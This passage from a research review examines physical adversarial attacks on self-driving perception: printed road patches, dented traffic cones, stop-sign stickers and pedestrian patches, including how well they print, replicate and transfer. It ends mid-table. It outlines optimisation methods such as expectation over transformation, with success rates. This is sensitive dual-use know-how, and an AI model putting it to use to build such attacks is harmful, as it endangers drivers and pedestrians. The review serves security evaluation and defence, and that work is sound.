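- A mesh is watertight if it would hold water, meaning that its surface has no gaps. Without this, it does not enclose a volume, and there is nothing solid to print.
- The self-intersection ratio is the percentage of triangles that cut through other triangles. A high ratio calls for a more precise and expensive printer.
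- Curvature measures how uneven the surface is. A common method adds up the angles that meet at a vertex and subtracts the sum from 360°. On a flat surface the result is 0. At the corner of a cube, where three right angles meet, it is 90°, or 1.57 in radians.

Every cone passed the first two tests, including those made without any effort to improve printability. Watertightness was expected because the optimiser moves vertices but never changes which ones are connected, so a mesh that starts without gaps stays that way. The result is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the cones.

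The other two measures varied widely. Cao and colleagues tried a smoothness penalty during optimisation and mesh simplification afterwards, which reduces the number of triangles. The attack success rate is the share of digital scenarios in which both the camera and LiDAR models of Apollo 5.5 missed the cone.

| Method | Self-intersecting triangles | Mean curvature | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
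| Neither | 88.73% | 1.68 | 100% |
| Smoothness penalty | 14.43% | 0.69 | 100% |
| Simplification | 38.96% | 1.42 | 90% |
| Both | 0.46% | 0.67 | 92% |

The smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between each vertex's movement and its neighbours' movements. Two neighbours that both move outwards by 2 cm add nothing to the penalty, but if one moves outwards by 2 cm and the other inwards by 2 cm, they add 16 because their movements differ by 4 cm. The penalty therefore suppresses jagged dents without smoothing the cone's original edges. With the penalty, the mean curvature was slightly below the 0.72 of an ordinary cone.

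The penalty did not reduce attack success, whereas simplification made the attack fail in 8% to 10% of scenarios. This is probably because the optimiser can compensate for a penalty while it is still shaping the cone, but simplification changes a finished shape that was tuned to fool the models. An attacker would accept the lower success rate only if the smoother mesh made the cone much cheaper to print. Cao and colleagues do not give prices, so it is hard to say whether it would.

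None of the four checks covers size. A cone one metre high needs an industrial printer, and the researchers printed theirs at a scale of 1:6.67 on a machine with a precision of 0.38 mm. At that scale, the 2 cm limit on moving a vertex in any one direction becomes 3 mm, about eight times the printer's precision, so the main dents should print clearly. They printed an earlier object, a 75 cm cube, at full size. Large adversarial shapes can therefore be made, but they are harder to obtain than a printed poster.

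### Natural looks and exact colours

Muted colours may need to be printed more accurately than bright ones, even though greys and browns lie well inside a printer's gamut.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed 2-by-4-metre posters that look like road surface and make camera-based detectors report a vehicle where there is none. To achieve this look, they trained an image generator on more than 2,000 drone photographs of roads. The natural look reduced the success rate in digital tests. Against BEVDet, a research detector with a ResNet50 image network, the road-style posters produced a false vehicle within two metres of the poster's centre in 62.6% of placements, compared with 91.0% for an earlier poster with vivid, abstract patterns.

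After printing posters for outdoor tests, Wang and colleagues concluded that the road-style patterns need high colour fidelity and that the vivid ones tolerate errors better. They observed this in practice and give no figures from a controlled comparison, but a simple example shows why it might be true. Suppose a road-style pattern depends on the difference between greys of 0.45 and 0.55, and a vivid one on the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. If each printed grey can be off by 0.05 in either direction, the road-style pattern's contrast can shrink from 0.1 to nothing, while the vivid pattern keeps at least 0.7 of its 0.8. The road-style pattern could therefore be the one that fails, even if its non-printability score is perfect.

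*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) limits how bright its patches can be and randomly changes their colours to imitate printing errors. The table shows how often its attack succeeded.

| Maximum brightness | No colour error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrestricted) | 89.4% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 84.2% | 67.2% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 68.6% | 27.3% |

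Without colour errors, the patch limited to 0.35 is as effective as the unrestricted one, so a purely digital test would suggest that darkening the patch does not weaken it. With errors of up to 20%, it falls 16 points behind. Each error was a percentage of the original value, so the colours of the darker patches changed less in absolute terms, yet these patches lost more effectiveness. The simulation is crude because its errors are random, whereas a printer tends to shift a given colour the same way everywhere, but it still supports what Wang and colleagues noticed.

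An attacker can reduce the conflict by spending more. Wang and colleagues printed on inexpensive banner fabric but suggest canvas for its better colour. The dirty-road patch may face the same difficulty. Its greys are easy to print approximately, but how closely they must match the design is a separate question.

Combining restrictions can also make an attack less successful. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, an unrestricted 1.2-metre decal succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 4.2% of cases. A decal that had to use printable colours, avoid fine detail and resemble an ordinary cargo marking succeeded in 0.1%. The comparison does not separate the effects of these restrictions, so most of the drop may come from having to resemble a cargo marking rather than from having to use printable colours.

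### Printable objects that do not work

A pattern optimised for printability can still have no effect once it is printed. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) uses a non-printability score to optimise patches that should make a detector see a stop sign. When the patches were printed, the detector's confidence in the stop sign stayed below the threshold of 0.5 in the frames shown. The paper attributes this to the score narrowing the range of colours. That is plausible, but the printed result alone cannot establish it, because the printer or the camera could also have removed the patch's effect.

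Telling these causes apart requires measuring how well the attack works with the unrestricted design on a computer, the printable design on a computer, and the printed design in front of a camera. The drop from the first measurement to the second is caused by making the design printable. Any further drop in the third is a failure of physical reproducibility, which restricting the colours can't be relied on to prevent.

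An attack may still be practical even if its print is imperfect. Wang and colleagues' posters printed with visibly wrong colours, yet in sunlight they still produced false vehicles in about half of the attempts. Wang and colleagues had randomly varied the brightness and contrast and added noise during training, which probably made the design less dependent on an exact print.

Shrestha and colleagues made the third measurement on a small scale. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. In the 21 pairs where the scaled camera height matched the simulation, the detector found the vehicle every time despite the decal. If the attack's true success rate is *q*, the probability of no successes in 21 independent attempts is (1 − *q*)²¹. This falls to 5% when *q* is 0.133, so they report 13.3% as an upper bound.

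The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 12.1%, just below that bound. If the printed decal worked as well as the simulated one, 21 attempts would produce no successes about 7% of the time. The bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to seven independent attempts, for which the bound would be about 35%.

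The bound applies to model vehicles seen from above and is not an estimate for a sign or patch seen from a car. But it does show that matching a decal's colours in print is not enough to establish whether the decal works. The printer could make every colour in the decal, yet the researchers could neither show that the decal worked nor rule out that it worked as well as in simulation. They estimate that distinguishing a rate of 12.1% from zero would take about a hundred usable pairs of photographs.

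## Whether the effect survives outside the computer

To test physical reproducibility, researchers make the object, record it with a real sensor and run the perception software on the recording. This differs from replication, in which another research group builds the attack and gets the same result. A team may show that its sign works in its own car park on its own copy of a detector, even if nobody else can repeat the result. An outside group may also match a published digital success rate without printing anything.

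### What a miniature keeps and loses

A full-size test needs a road without traffic and a research vehicle, which Shen and colleagues say costs about $250,000. The road-patch and traffic-cone teams therefore built miniature scenes.

The method works because how large an object looks to a camera depends on its size divided by its distance. A patch 1 metre long that begins 60 centimetres away fills the same part of the picture as a 12-metre patch that begins 7.2 metres away, as long as the camera is lowered in proportion. The ink, paper, lens and image sensor are real, so the test includes printing errors and camera noise.

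Other conditions do not scale down with the miniature road. A lens focused on the road ahead may blur something half a metre away. A camera on a tripod records no motion blur, but a car at 72 km/h moves 10 centimetres during a 5-millisecond exposure, which smears fine detail on the road just ahead. The miniature road is also a flat photograph of asphalt, whereas real asphalt is rough, and a sheet laid on it wrinkles and collects tyre marks.

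A scale model reproduces the geometry of a LiDAR scan but exaggerates its errors. The lasers fan out at fixed angles, so a 15-centimetre cone at 45 centimetres catches as many beams as a 1-metre cone at 3 metres. But the width of each beam and the error in each distance reading don't shrink with the model, and researchers enlarge these errors when they scale the point cloud up to road size before running the software on it. At a scale of 1:6.67, a 1-centimetre error becomes nearly 7 centimetres, more than three times the 2-centimetre limit on the cone's dents. Such errors might hide the dents, which would make the attack look weaker than it is, or make any small object hard to recognise, which would make the attack look stronger.

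### The patch and the cone on paper roads

Sato and colleagues printed a bird's-eye image of a road on large sheets of paper, joined the sheets into a straight lane and laid the printed patch on top. At 1:12 scale, the lane was 30 centimetres wide and the patch 40 centimetres by 1 metre. They used an office laser printer and mounted OpenPilot's official dashcam on a tripod. They compared steering angles because a camera on a tripod cannot leave its lane.

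In the digital design, the patch made OpenPilot steer 23.4° to the left at this position. In front of the paper road, OpenPilot's steering output was 24.5° to the left with the patch and 0.9° to the right without it.

The designed and observed angles differ by less than 5%, which is good evidence that the pattern survives office printing and capture by a real camera. The effect also persisted under other lamps and from other viewpoints. But no car turned in these tests, and OpenPilot lets the steering angle change by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second, so reaching 24.5° would take almost a second of similar steering requests. At 72 km/h a car travels about 20 metres in that time, and its camera records the patch from a new distance in every frame.

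The control in this test was a road with no patch. A plain grey patch would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether the software reacted to the pattern or to any sheet lying across the lane.

Cao and colleagues set their printed cones on a 1:6.67-scale paper road, photographed them with a phone and scanned them with a 16-beam LiDAR. They tried 20 random positions within a 6-centimetre square. The models from Apollo 5.5 detected the ordinary cone at 19 positions, but the camera and LiDAR models both missed the adversarial cone at 18. The software found the adversarial cone at the one position where it missed the ordinary one.

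The researchers had optimised this cone using images and scans of the paper road itself as the background, so the test doesn't show whether a cone designed for one place works in another. They chose the 6-centimetre square because the ordinary cone was easiest to detect there, which gives a clean comparison but provides little evidence about places where detection is less reliable.

The distance is a more serious limitation. The 45 centimetres between the sensors and the cone correspond to 3 to 3.5 metres on a road. Cao and colleagues say a car must detect an obstacle from at least 7 metres away, because it needs about that far to brake from 40 km/h. A cone that disappeared only at 3 metres would disappear too late to matter. Their digital tests did cover longer distances.

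### A full-size cube

Early in the project, Cao and colleagues tested a full-size printed version of their adversarial 75-centimetre cube using a vehicle with a 64-beam LiDAR. They put the cube on a rarely used road and drove around it. The LiDAR model from Apollo 2.5, the latest version at the time, detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames.

This result is stronger evidence than either miniature, because nothing needed scaling and the sensor was on a moving vehicle. A LiDAR of this type commonly completes ten rotations a second, so 108 frames cover only about 11 seconds. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they do not count as separate trials. But the difference between detection rates of 1% and 85% is too large for such a short sample to explain.

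The test covered only LiDAR, because the team lost access to the vehicle before it could add a camera. A car with both sensors might have detected the cube with its camera. The test also used a cube rather than the cone, so its 107 misses cannot make up for what the miniature test left out.

### Why the ordinary object matters

A detector can miss an object for many reasons unrelated to an attack. The object may be small, unusual or badly lit. Without the ordinary box, nobody could tell how many of the 107 misses were due to the cube's shape. If *d*₀ is the detection rate for the ordinary object and *d*₁ the rate for the adversarial one, the share of detections that the attack removes is

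(*d*₀ − *d*₁) / *d*₀.

For the cube, this is (84.8 − 0.9) / 84.8, or about 99%, so the control barely changes the conclusion. It matters more in another of Cao and colleagues' miniature tests, which used the older LiDAR model from Apollo 2.5. The adversarial cone escaped detection at 17 of 20 positions, a raw success rate of 85%. But the software also missed the ordinary cone at four positions, and three of the 17 successes were at those positions. The formula gives 81%.

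Some of the same researchers had tested an earlier printed object in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Apollo missed it in all 36 frames from a passing car, but it also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames, so about a third of the misses might have happened anyway.

An ordinary object can even work better than an adversarial one. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-ran a 2020 attack that puts a specially shaped object on a car's roof so that other cars' LiDAR misses the whole vehicle. They compared it with a plain, slightly flattened sphere of similar size and with a new attack of their own. The table shows the PointPillar detector's accuracy in the CARLA simulator as mean average precision, where 1 is the best score.

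| Driving scene | Nothing on roof | Plain sphere | 2020 attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Following a car, with an obstacle | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Following a car | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Overtaking to follow a farther car | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

In the scene with an obstacle, the 2020 attack and the plain sphere both lower the score from 0.71 to 0.52. The new attack lowers it by 0.27, but the sphere alone accounts for 0.19 of that. On real LiDAR recordings with another detector, PV-RCNN, the 2020 attack's optimised shape reduced accuracy by only 7.0%, while the unoptimised sphere reduced it by 21.5%.

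These comparisons use recorded and simulated data. Cheng and colleagues also printed an object and showed it to a real LiDAR, but they left physical tests out of their formal protocol because they are costly and lack common standards. They also set reflectivity, the strength of the returning laser pulse, to zero for every point, although on a road a glossy object and a matt one of the same shape could give different results.

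Printed patterns need the same check. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put patches on people in images from eight datasets and counted the images in which the detector missed at least one person completely. With YOLOv4, a patch of random noise succeeded in 18.2% of images, and the patch that Thys and colleagues had designed for the older YOLOv2 succeeded in 19.5%. The new patch succeeded in 31.2%, 13 percentage points more than noise.

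### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Cao, Zhang and colleagues also tested their patch outdoors, printed on A4 paper and attached to the chest of a person standing still and facing the car. The car approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h while a phone inside it filmed, and the researchers ran detectors on the video. When the person held a blank sheet, the small model YOLOv4-tiny detected a person with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it failed to detect the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds, during roughly the last 4 metres. Three older patches prevented detection for between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds.

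The blank sheet is a good control because it rules out the possibility that any paper on the chest hides a person from the detector. The 2.3 seconds are less impressive than they sound, because they depend on the car's speed. A car at 7 km/h covers about 4.5 metres in that time, but a car at 50 km/h covers the same distance in a third of a second. The researchers concentrated on close range because they consider attacks at longer distances unlikely to cause much danger. This makes sense at 7 km/h, but at 40 km/h, a car that is 4 metres from a pedestrian and has not begun to brake will hit them even if the detector works from then on.

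They report one duration for each patch and acknowledge that they could not fully control the background, weather, light and position between recordings. The difference between 0.30 and 0.40 seconds therefore means little, though 2.3 seconds is probably too long to be due to chance variation in one recording. The test did not include a walking pedestrian, a car's own camera or any software that decides when to brake.

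In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered a 1:18 model car with camouflage printed on matt plastic film. They counted an attack as successful when a detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Simulator | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to design the camouflage | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
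| Vision transformers, a newer type of image network | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The camouflage lost 9 to 11 percentage points outside the simulator. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes. They may be right, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the scenes from that of the printed colours, the shine of the film or the camera. The loss is small compared with that of Shrestha and colleagues' decals, which never hid a model vehicle in 21 usable pairs of photographs. A likely reason is that camouflage over the bodywork gives the attacker far more surface than a decal on top of the vehicle.

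Because the test used a toy car, the detector may have failed on some photographs even without the camouflage. If it failed on one in ten photographs of the bare model, some of the 66% to 73% success rates would be due to the toy and not to the camouflage. The researchers show examples of the bare model but do not report its failure rate alongside the success rates. The test also does not show how well several square metres of film would work on a full-size car that is dirty, wet or moving.

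The A4 test has the better control and uses a moving camera, but it covers only one person on one road. The model-car test covers more detectors, angles and distances, but all its photographs are of toy-sized models. Neither test is clearly closer to a real attack, and neither involves a car driving itself.

### Rebuilding published attacks

In all the physical tests described so far, teams tested their own attacks, apart from a few comparisons with rival ones. A team knows which settings make its attack work and may unintentionally choose conditions that favor it. Replication by outsiders can check for this bias.

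Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, set out to test published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors. None of the attacks came with source code, and none of the original authors could provide it when asked. The researchers therefore rebuilt two of the attacks from the papers and printed full-size signs on sheets joined together.

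One of these was RP₂, a 2018 attack that covers parts of a sign with stickers. Its designers had reported a success rate of 63.5% at distances of up to 9 metres. The rebuilt version reached 61.0% outdoors under the same conditions, a close match given the different printer, camera and street.

Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested an attack known as SIB, using images that its developers supplied from their own physical tests. They printed the images and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. The sign designed for the detector YOLOv3 succeeded in 53.1% of cases, but the one designed for Faster R-CNN succeeded in only 5.2%. The Faster R-CNN sign's success rate was about 47% between 40 and 45 metres and zero in the other eight distance ranges.

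Since the images came from the original authors, a mistake in rebuilding the pattern cannot explain this failure. The filming method differed from that of earlier studies, in which the camera moved straight towards the sign, but the YOLOv3 sign worked reasonably well when filmed the same way. Wang, Luo and colleagues suspect the detector, because their version of Faster R-CNN came from a public toolbox and may have different weights from the original authors' copy. If they are right, an attack may depend on the particular training run, and an attacker would need to know more than which type of network a car uses.

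*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a later study by an overlapping group, rebuilt all three leading attacks. The researchers again had no source code, but they consulted the original authors.

| Attack | Reported success rate | Rebuilt in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB (2019) | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE (2022) | 98.8% | 98.7% |

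RP₂ and FTE replicated almost exactly, but SIB performed 24 points better than originally reported. The researchers attribute such differences to the optimisation settings and the photographs used in the optimisation, which the papers do not fully specify. The strength of an attack built from the same published method can therefore depend on who builds it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues first confirmed that their copies of the attacks worked on research models, then tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They drove towards the signs at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park, three times for each of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The cars recognised the ordinary signs in every run. The attacks hid the sign in only two combinations, both with the stop sign and the same car. This is a success rate of 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported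 for attacks on models other than the one used in the design.

Three runs are too few to show that any one combination is harmless, because an attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail all three about one time in 20. But 28 failures out of 30 make it very unlikely that these attacks generally work on such cars. The result is much more informative because the rebuilt attacks had first matched or exceeded their published rates. Otherwise, a critic could have blamed the failures on bad copies. Wang, Luo and colleagues had the same advantage when their simulated car stopped for every attacked sign.

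### Code and artifact evaluation

Rebuilding an attack from a paper takes weeks, and shared code would save most of that work. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that 7 of 34 papers on driving AI from security conferences had public source code. Among papers on sensor attacks, 1 of 12 did. At computer-vision and machine-learning conferences, more than half did. The teams behind the road patch and the cone put their code and data online.

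Shen and colleagues think the main obstacle is hardware, because an attack with lasers or sound needs equipment that can't be downloaded. This is convincing for sensor attacks, but it does not explain the stop-sign attacks, which require little more than a computer and a printer.

Working code is also scarce in security research more broadly. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking nearly 750 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences, published from 2013 to 2022, according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). Only 40% of the papers came with artifacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind a paper, and 44% of those artifacts ran. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) puts the resulting share of papers with available, working code at roughly 18%.

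Many conferences now offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers test submitted artifacts and award badges. Authors can decline without penalty, and the check usually comes after acceptance, so a failure does not stop publication. Some badges certify only that the code is complete, documented and runnable. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in whether artifacts were available or worked after conferences introduced artifact evaluation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites another study of security conferences that found better reproducibility with evaluation. Both findings may be right, because evaluation could improve the artifacts that authors choose to submit while doing little for the many papers whose authors submit nothing.

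Researchers are also trying out language-model agents that run artifacts and reproduce results, which could reduce reviewers' work. For a physical attack, these agents can reproduce only the digital part. To repeat the rest, another group needs the exact file sent to the printer, the type of paper or film, the camera settings, the detector's weights and preferably the raw recordings. With the recordings, outsiders could at least test other detectors on the same footage without printing anything. For hardware, Shen and colleagues recommend publishing circuit diagrams, parts lists and detailed procedures. They cite a team that did this for a device that spoofs LiDAR with laser pulses, after which other groups reproduced and extended the attack.

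## Whether the effect holds across distance, angle, light and models

As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the camera image, and the angle and light change. Researchers at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that the car would still recognise the sign most of the time, because a pattern that fools the software from one position would fail from most others.

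### The dispute over moving cameras

OpenAI replied within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) started with a picture of a cat, altered so that an image classifier labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by just 0.2% made the attack fail, which supported the Illinois group's observation. But when OpenAI optimised a picture against many randomly resized copies at once, the result fooled the classifier at every size OpenAI wanted.

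This was only a partial answer, because the Illinois group's claim concerned object detectors. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, but a detector must also find the object, and it places its boxes imprecisely, which could easily disrupt a carefully designed pattern. The Illinois researchers settled this point themselves in December with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, across digital image sequences and with physical objects, although they had to make large changes. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, published on Robohub, another group described how stickers on a real stop sign hid it from YOLO in almost every frame of a video.

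The Illinois group was right about patterns designed for a single view, but its conclusion about cars did not hold because an attacker can design patterns for many views, as the researcher Nicolas Papernot told Quartz at the time.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to do this is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) presents as a general method. The attacker chooses a set *T* of transformations, such as rotations and changes in size or brightness, and a probability for each. The attacker then looks for the altered image *x*′ that maximises

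Eₜ[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))], subject to Eₜ[*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))] ≤ *ε*

Eₜ is the average over transformations *t* drawn at random from *T*. *P* is the probability that the model gives *y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second part limits the average visible difference *d* between the altered image and the original *x* after both undergo the same transformation.

The optimiser estimates this average because nobody can calculate it over every possible view. At each step it draws a few random transformations and adjusts the pixels in the direction that most improves the attack on average across them. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method's inventors also used it to design the surface of 3D-printed objects, and later researchers extended it to Faster R-CNN.

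*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) makes clear that the attacker chooses the distribution of transformations. This choice largely determines what the attack can do. Suppose one pattern works 95% of the time between 5 and 10 metres and never beyond that, while another works 60% of the time at every distance from 5 to 30 metres. If the distribution covers only 5 to 10 metres, the optimiser selects the first pattern. If it covers 5 to 30 metres evenly, the first pattern averages only 19%, so the optimiser selects the second. The weighting within the range also matters, because a car approaching a sign at constant speed records more frames in which the sign looks small than large.

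Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured this dependence in *AdvScene*. They designed patches with four versions of EOT and tested them from many viewpoints in computer reconstructions of real scenes.

| Version of EOT | Rotation | Change in size | Views per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 1 | Almost no success away from the original view |
| Weak | Up to 5° | 0.95 to 1.05 | 4 | Slightly better |
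| Strong | Up to 20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | 8 | Success over a much wider range |
| Very strong | Up to 30° | 0.6 to 1.4 | 16 | No consistent gain over strong |

The number of views per step rose along with the range, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. But a second test suggests that geometry is the main factor. Patches designed with only rotations, shifts, and changes in size and perspective did almost as well across viewing angles as those designed with all the transformations. Patches designed with only blur, noise and image compression hardly worked.

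Even the strong version covers only part of the change in a sign's apparent size as a car approaches. Its largest size is about 1.8 times its smallest, whereas a sign looks eight times as large at 5 metres as at 40. An attacker who wants to cover the whole approach needs a wider range of sizes than these versions use, but the results for the very strong version suggest that simply widening the range may not help much.

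EOT also assumes that the attack doesn't change the camera's viewpoint, which is wrong for an attack on steering. Once the road patch makes a car drift left, the camera sees the rest of the patch from further left. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's movement while designing their patch, and compared the result with a patch optimised by EOT for a single camera frame. With patches 36 metres long, theirs succeeded in 100% of scenarios and the EOT patch in 50%. At 12 metres, theirs succeeded in 66% and the EOT patch in none. EOT might have done better if it had used views from the whole approach, so part of the difference may come from using a weak version of the method.

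### Other positions on the road

Cao and colleagues applied EOT to their traffic cone, using random rotations and shifts along the ground. They drew the cone into camera images and LiDAR scans from 100 driving scenarios, at 20 random positions in each of three distance ranges spanning 5 to 35 metres. The camera and LiDAR models both missed the cone about 80% of the time without EOT and about 96% with it. The average gain of 20.5% they report is relative to the rate without EOT; the difference is about 16 percentage points.

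These distances are relevant to driving because they match the braking distances for speeds of roughly 30 to 90 km/h. The sideways range is much narrower, with the cone never more than 10 centimetres from the centre line of the car's path, because the researchers assumed smooth driving in the middle of the lane. The test therefore does not cover a car changing lanes or a cone that wind has moved by half a metre.

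The success rate barely changes with distance, which is also surprising because a cone fills far fewer pixels at 30 metres than at 10. Perhaps the dents become harder to make out farther away while every cone becomes harder to detect, and the two effects cancel. A benign control at each distance would have tested this, but the published comparison has none.

Sato and colleagues tested whether the road patch worked when the car did not follow the predicted path. In recorded footage, they added random errors to the car's movement at every control step. The patch succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios when these errors shifted the car by an average of 34 centimetres from its expected position, and in 95% when the average shift was 1 metre. They also started the car from 27 positions in the lane. Starting up to a metre further forward made almost no difference, but starting near the edge of the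 lane reduced the success rate to between 88% and 94%.

The printed miniature gave similarly steady results. The researchers placed the dashcam at 45 positions, combining nine places across the lane with five distances equivalent to 5 to 9 metres on a real road. OpenPilot's steering command was always between about 23° and 26° to the left. This is good evidence that the printed patch still works when the car's position across the lane changes. But the distances span only 4 metres, which a car at 72 km/h covers in a fifth of a second, so the test provides little evidence about a longer approach.

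### Light

Sato and colleagues also tested the miniature under 12 combinations of studio lamps, room lights and window blinds. In the ten brightest, the requested steering angle stayed between 23.9° and 24.5° to the left. In the two darkest, it fell to about 20° or 21°, still far from the 0.9° to the right requested without a patch.

The brightness ranged from 15 to 1,210 lux, the unit for the amount of light falling on a surface. This sounds wide but leaves out much of the day:

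| Condition | Typical brightness | Within the tested range |
|---|---|---|
| Bright sunlight | 111,000 lux | No |
| Shade under a clear midday sky | 20,000 lux | No |
| Overcast midday | 1,000 to 2,000 lux | Lower part only |
| Clear sunrise or sunset | 400 lux | Yes |
| Full moon | 0.25 lux | No |

The researchers think the consistent results may come from the camera's automatic exposure, which made all but the two darkest images look similar. If so, the patch might also work in brighter light. But exposure control cannot remove glare or the hard shadow of a tree across the pattern, and at night the car's headlights would light the patch from a low angle.

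Light seemed to matter much more for the road-style posters of Wang and colleagues. Their printed poster succeeded in 49.4% of attempts in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. It succeeded in 40.2% when wrinkled and 43.8% when partly covered. The poster evidently remained sensitive to its surroundings even though brightness and contrast were varied during its design. However, moving indoors also changes the floor and background, so the test can't isolate the effect of light.

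### Other models

An attacker who doesn't know which software a car runs needs the object to transfer, meaning it must work on models it wasn't designed for. Besides transfer, papers often report how well the design method works when the attacker can redesign the object for each model. Sato and colleagues' method succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three versions of OpenPilot's lane-detection network when they designed a new patch for each. When they used a patch designed for one version on the other two, the average success rate was 63%.

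The three networks differ considerably in design, ranging from 1.6 million parameters and 49 layers to 4.2 million parameters and 124 layers. But all three came from the same developer and did the same job, so the 63% does not measure how a patch designed on OpenPilot would affect another manufacturer's car. The researchers chose these networks because they knew of no other open-source production system.

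Cao and colleagues' attack had an average transfer rate of about 75%, measured with an adversarial toy car, not the traffic cone. They tested four combinations of two LiDAR models and two camera models, which gives 12 possible transfers from one combination to another. In eight of these, one of the two models stays the same, and the toy car was already designed to fool that model. The 75% is therefore probably higher than the rate when both models change. They tested the cone's transfer only in miniature, and again changed only the LiDAR model.

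More recent attacks on pedestrian detectors cover more models. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, designed patches on eight detectors and tested each patch on all eight. They scored detection accuracy as a percentage of what each detector found without a patch, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Their results are hard to interpret because the table's labels contradict the text. According to the labels, a patch designed on YOLOv2 cuts YOLOv4's accuracy to 0.08%, and one designed on YOLOv4 leaves YOLOv2 with 37.16%. The text swaps these two figures.

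The text is more likely to be right than the labels. If the labels were correct, patches designed on YOLOv2 would damage six other detectors more than YOLOv2. On the text's reading, YOLOv2 is an old detector that every patch defeats, while Faster R-CNN keeps 32% to 44% of its accuracy on one of the two image collections when the patch comes from another model. An average over the attacked detectors would then depend heavily on how many easily defeated ones the researchers included. The comparisons also lack a patch of random noise. In an earlier test on images of people, such a patch accounted for much of the apparent effect.

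An ordinary picture can work on several models without optimisation. Wang and colleagues digitally placed photographs of real vehicles on the road as posters. Optimisation made little difference against the detector BEVDet4D with a ResNet50 image network, where the photographs produced a false vehicle in 45.1% of placements and the optimised posters did so in 49.1%. It was essential against BEVFormer with the same kind of image network, where the rates were 6.3% for the photographs and 44.5% for the optimised posters. A photograph of a car on the asphalt would also be much more noticeable than an optimised poster.

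All these transfers are between models that researchers can download. Closed systems seem harder to attack, since the rebuilt stop-sign attacks mostly failed on commercial cars.

### Placing patches in real scenes

Photographing one printed patch from hundreds of positions is slow, and on a public road it may be dangerous. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, shared sets of images or scenes for comparing attacks. APRICOT, from 2020, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in everyday surroundings. REAP, from 2023, digitally adds patches to signs in real driving images and adjusts them to each sign's orientation and lighting. Yuan and Zhang value both for their realism but object that each image captures just one distance, angle and background. Driving simulators can vary all three, but their streets are artificial.

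AdvScene is an attempt to combine the two approaches:

1. The researchers photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it in three dimensions with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a large number of small, soft-edged blobs of colour.
2. They choose one view, called the anchor view, and optimise a patch for it.
3. They attach the patch to the object's surface in the reconstruction and leave the rest of the scene as it was.
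4. They render the scene from other viewpoints, with and without the patch, and run the perception model on the images.

The third step is the difficult one because many three-dimensional arrangements look identical from the anchor view. A patch floating slightly in front of the sign would look right from that view but wrong from the side. The software therefore limits how far each new blob can move from the surface.

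The result is what Yuan and Zhang call an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the attack works. If *θ* is one combination of camera position, direction and zoom, and *S*(*θ*) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

*E* = {*θ* : *S*(*θ*) = 1}

For attacks that hide an object, they also subtract the failures that happen without a patch:

attack gain = success rate with the patch − failure rate without it

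To check the reconstructions, the researchers printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They compared the attack success rate in these photographs with the rates predicted by AdvScene and by the common shortcut of digitally stretching a flat patch to fit the view and pasting it in. The table shows some of the results.

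| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Flat patch | AdvScene |
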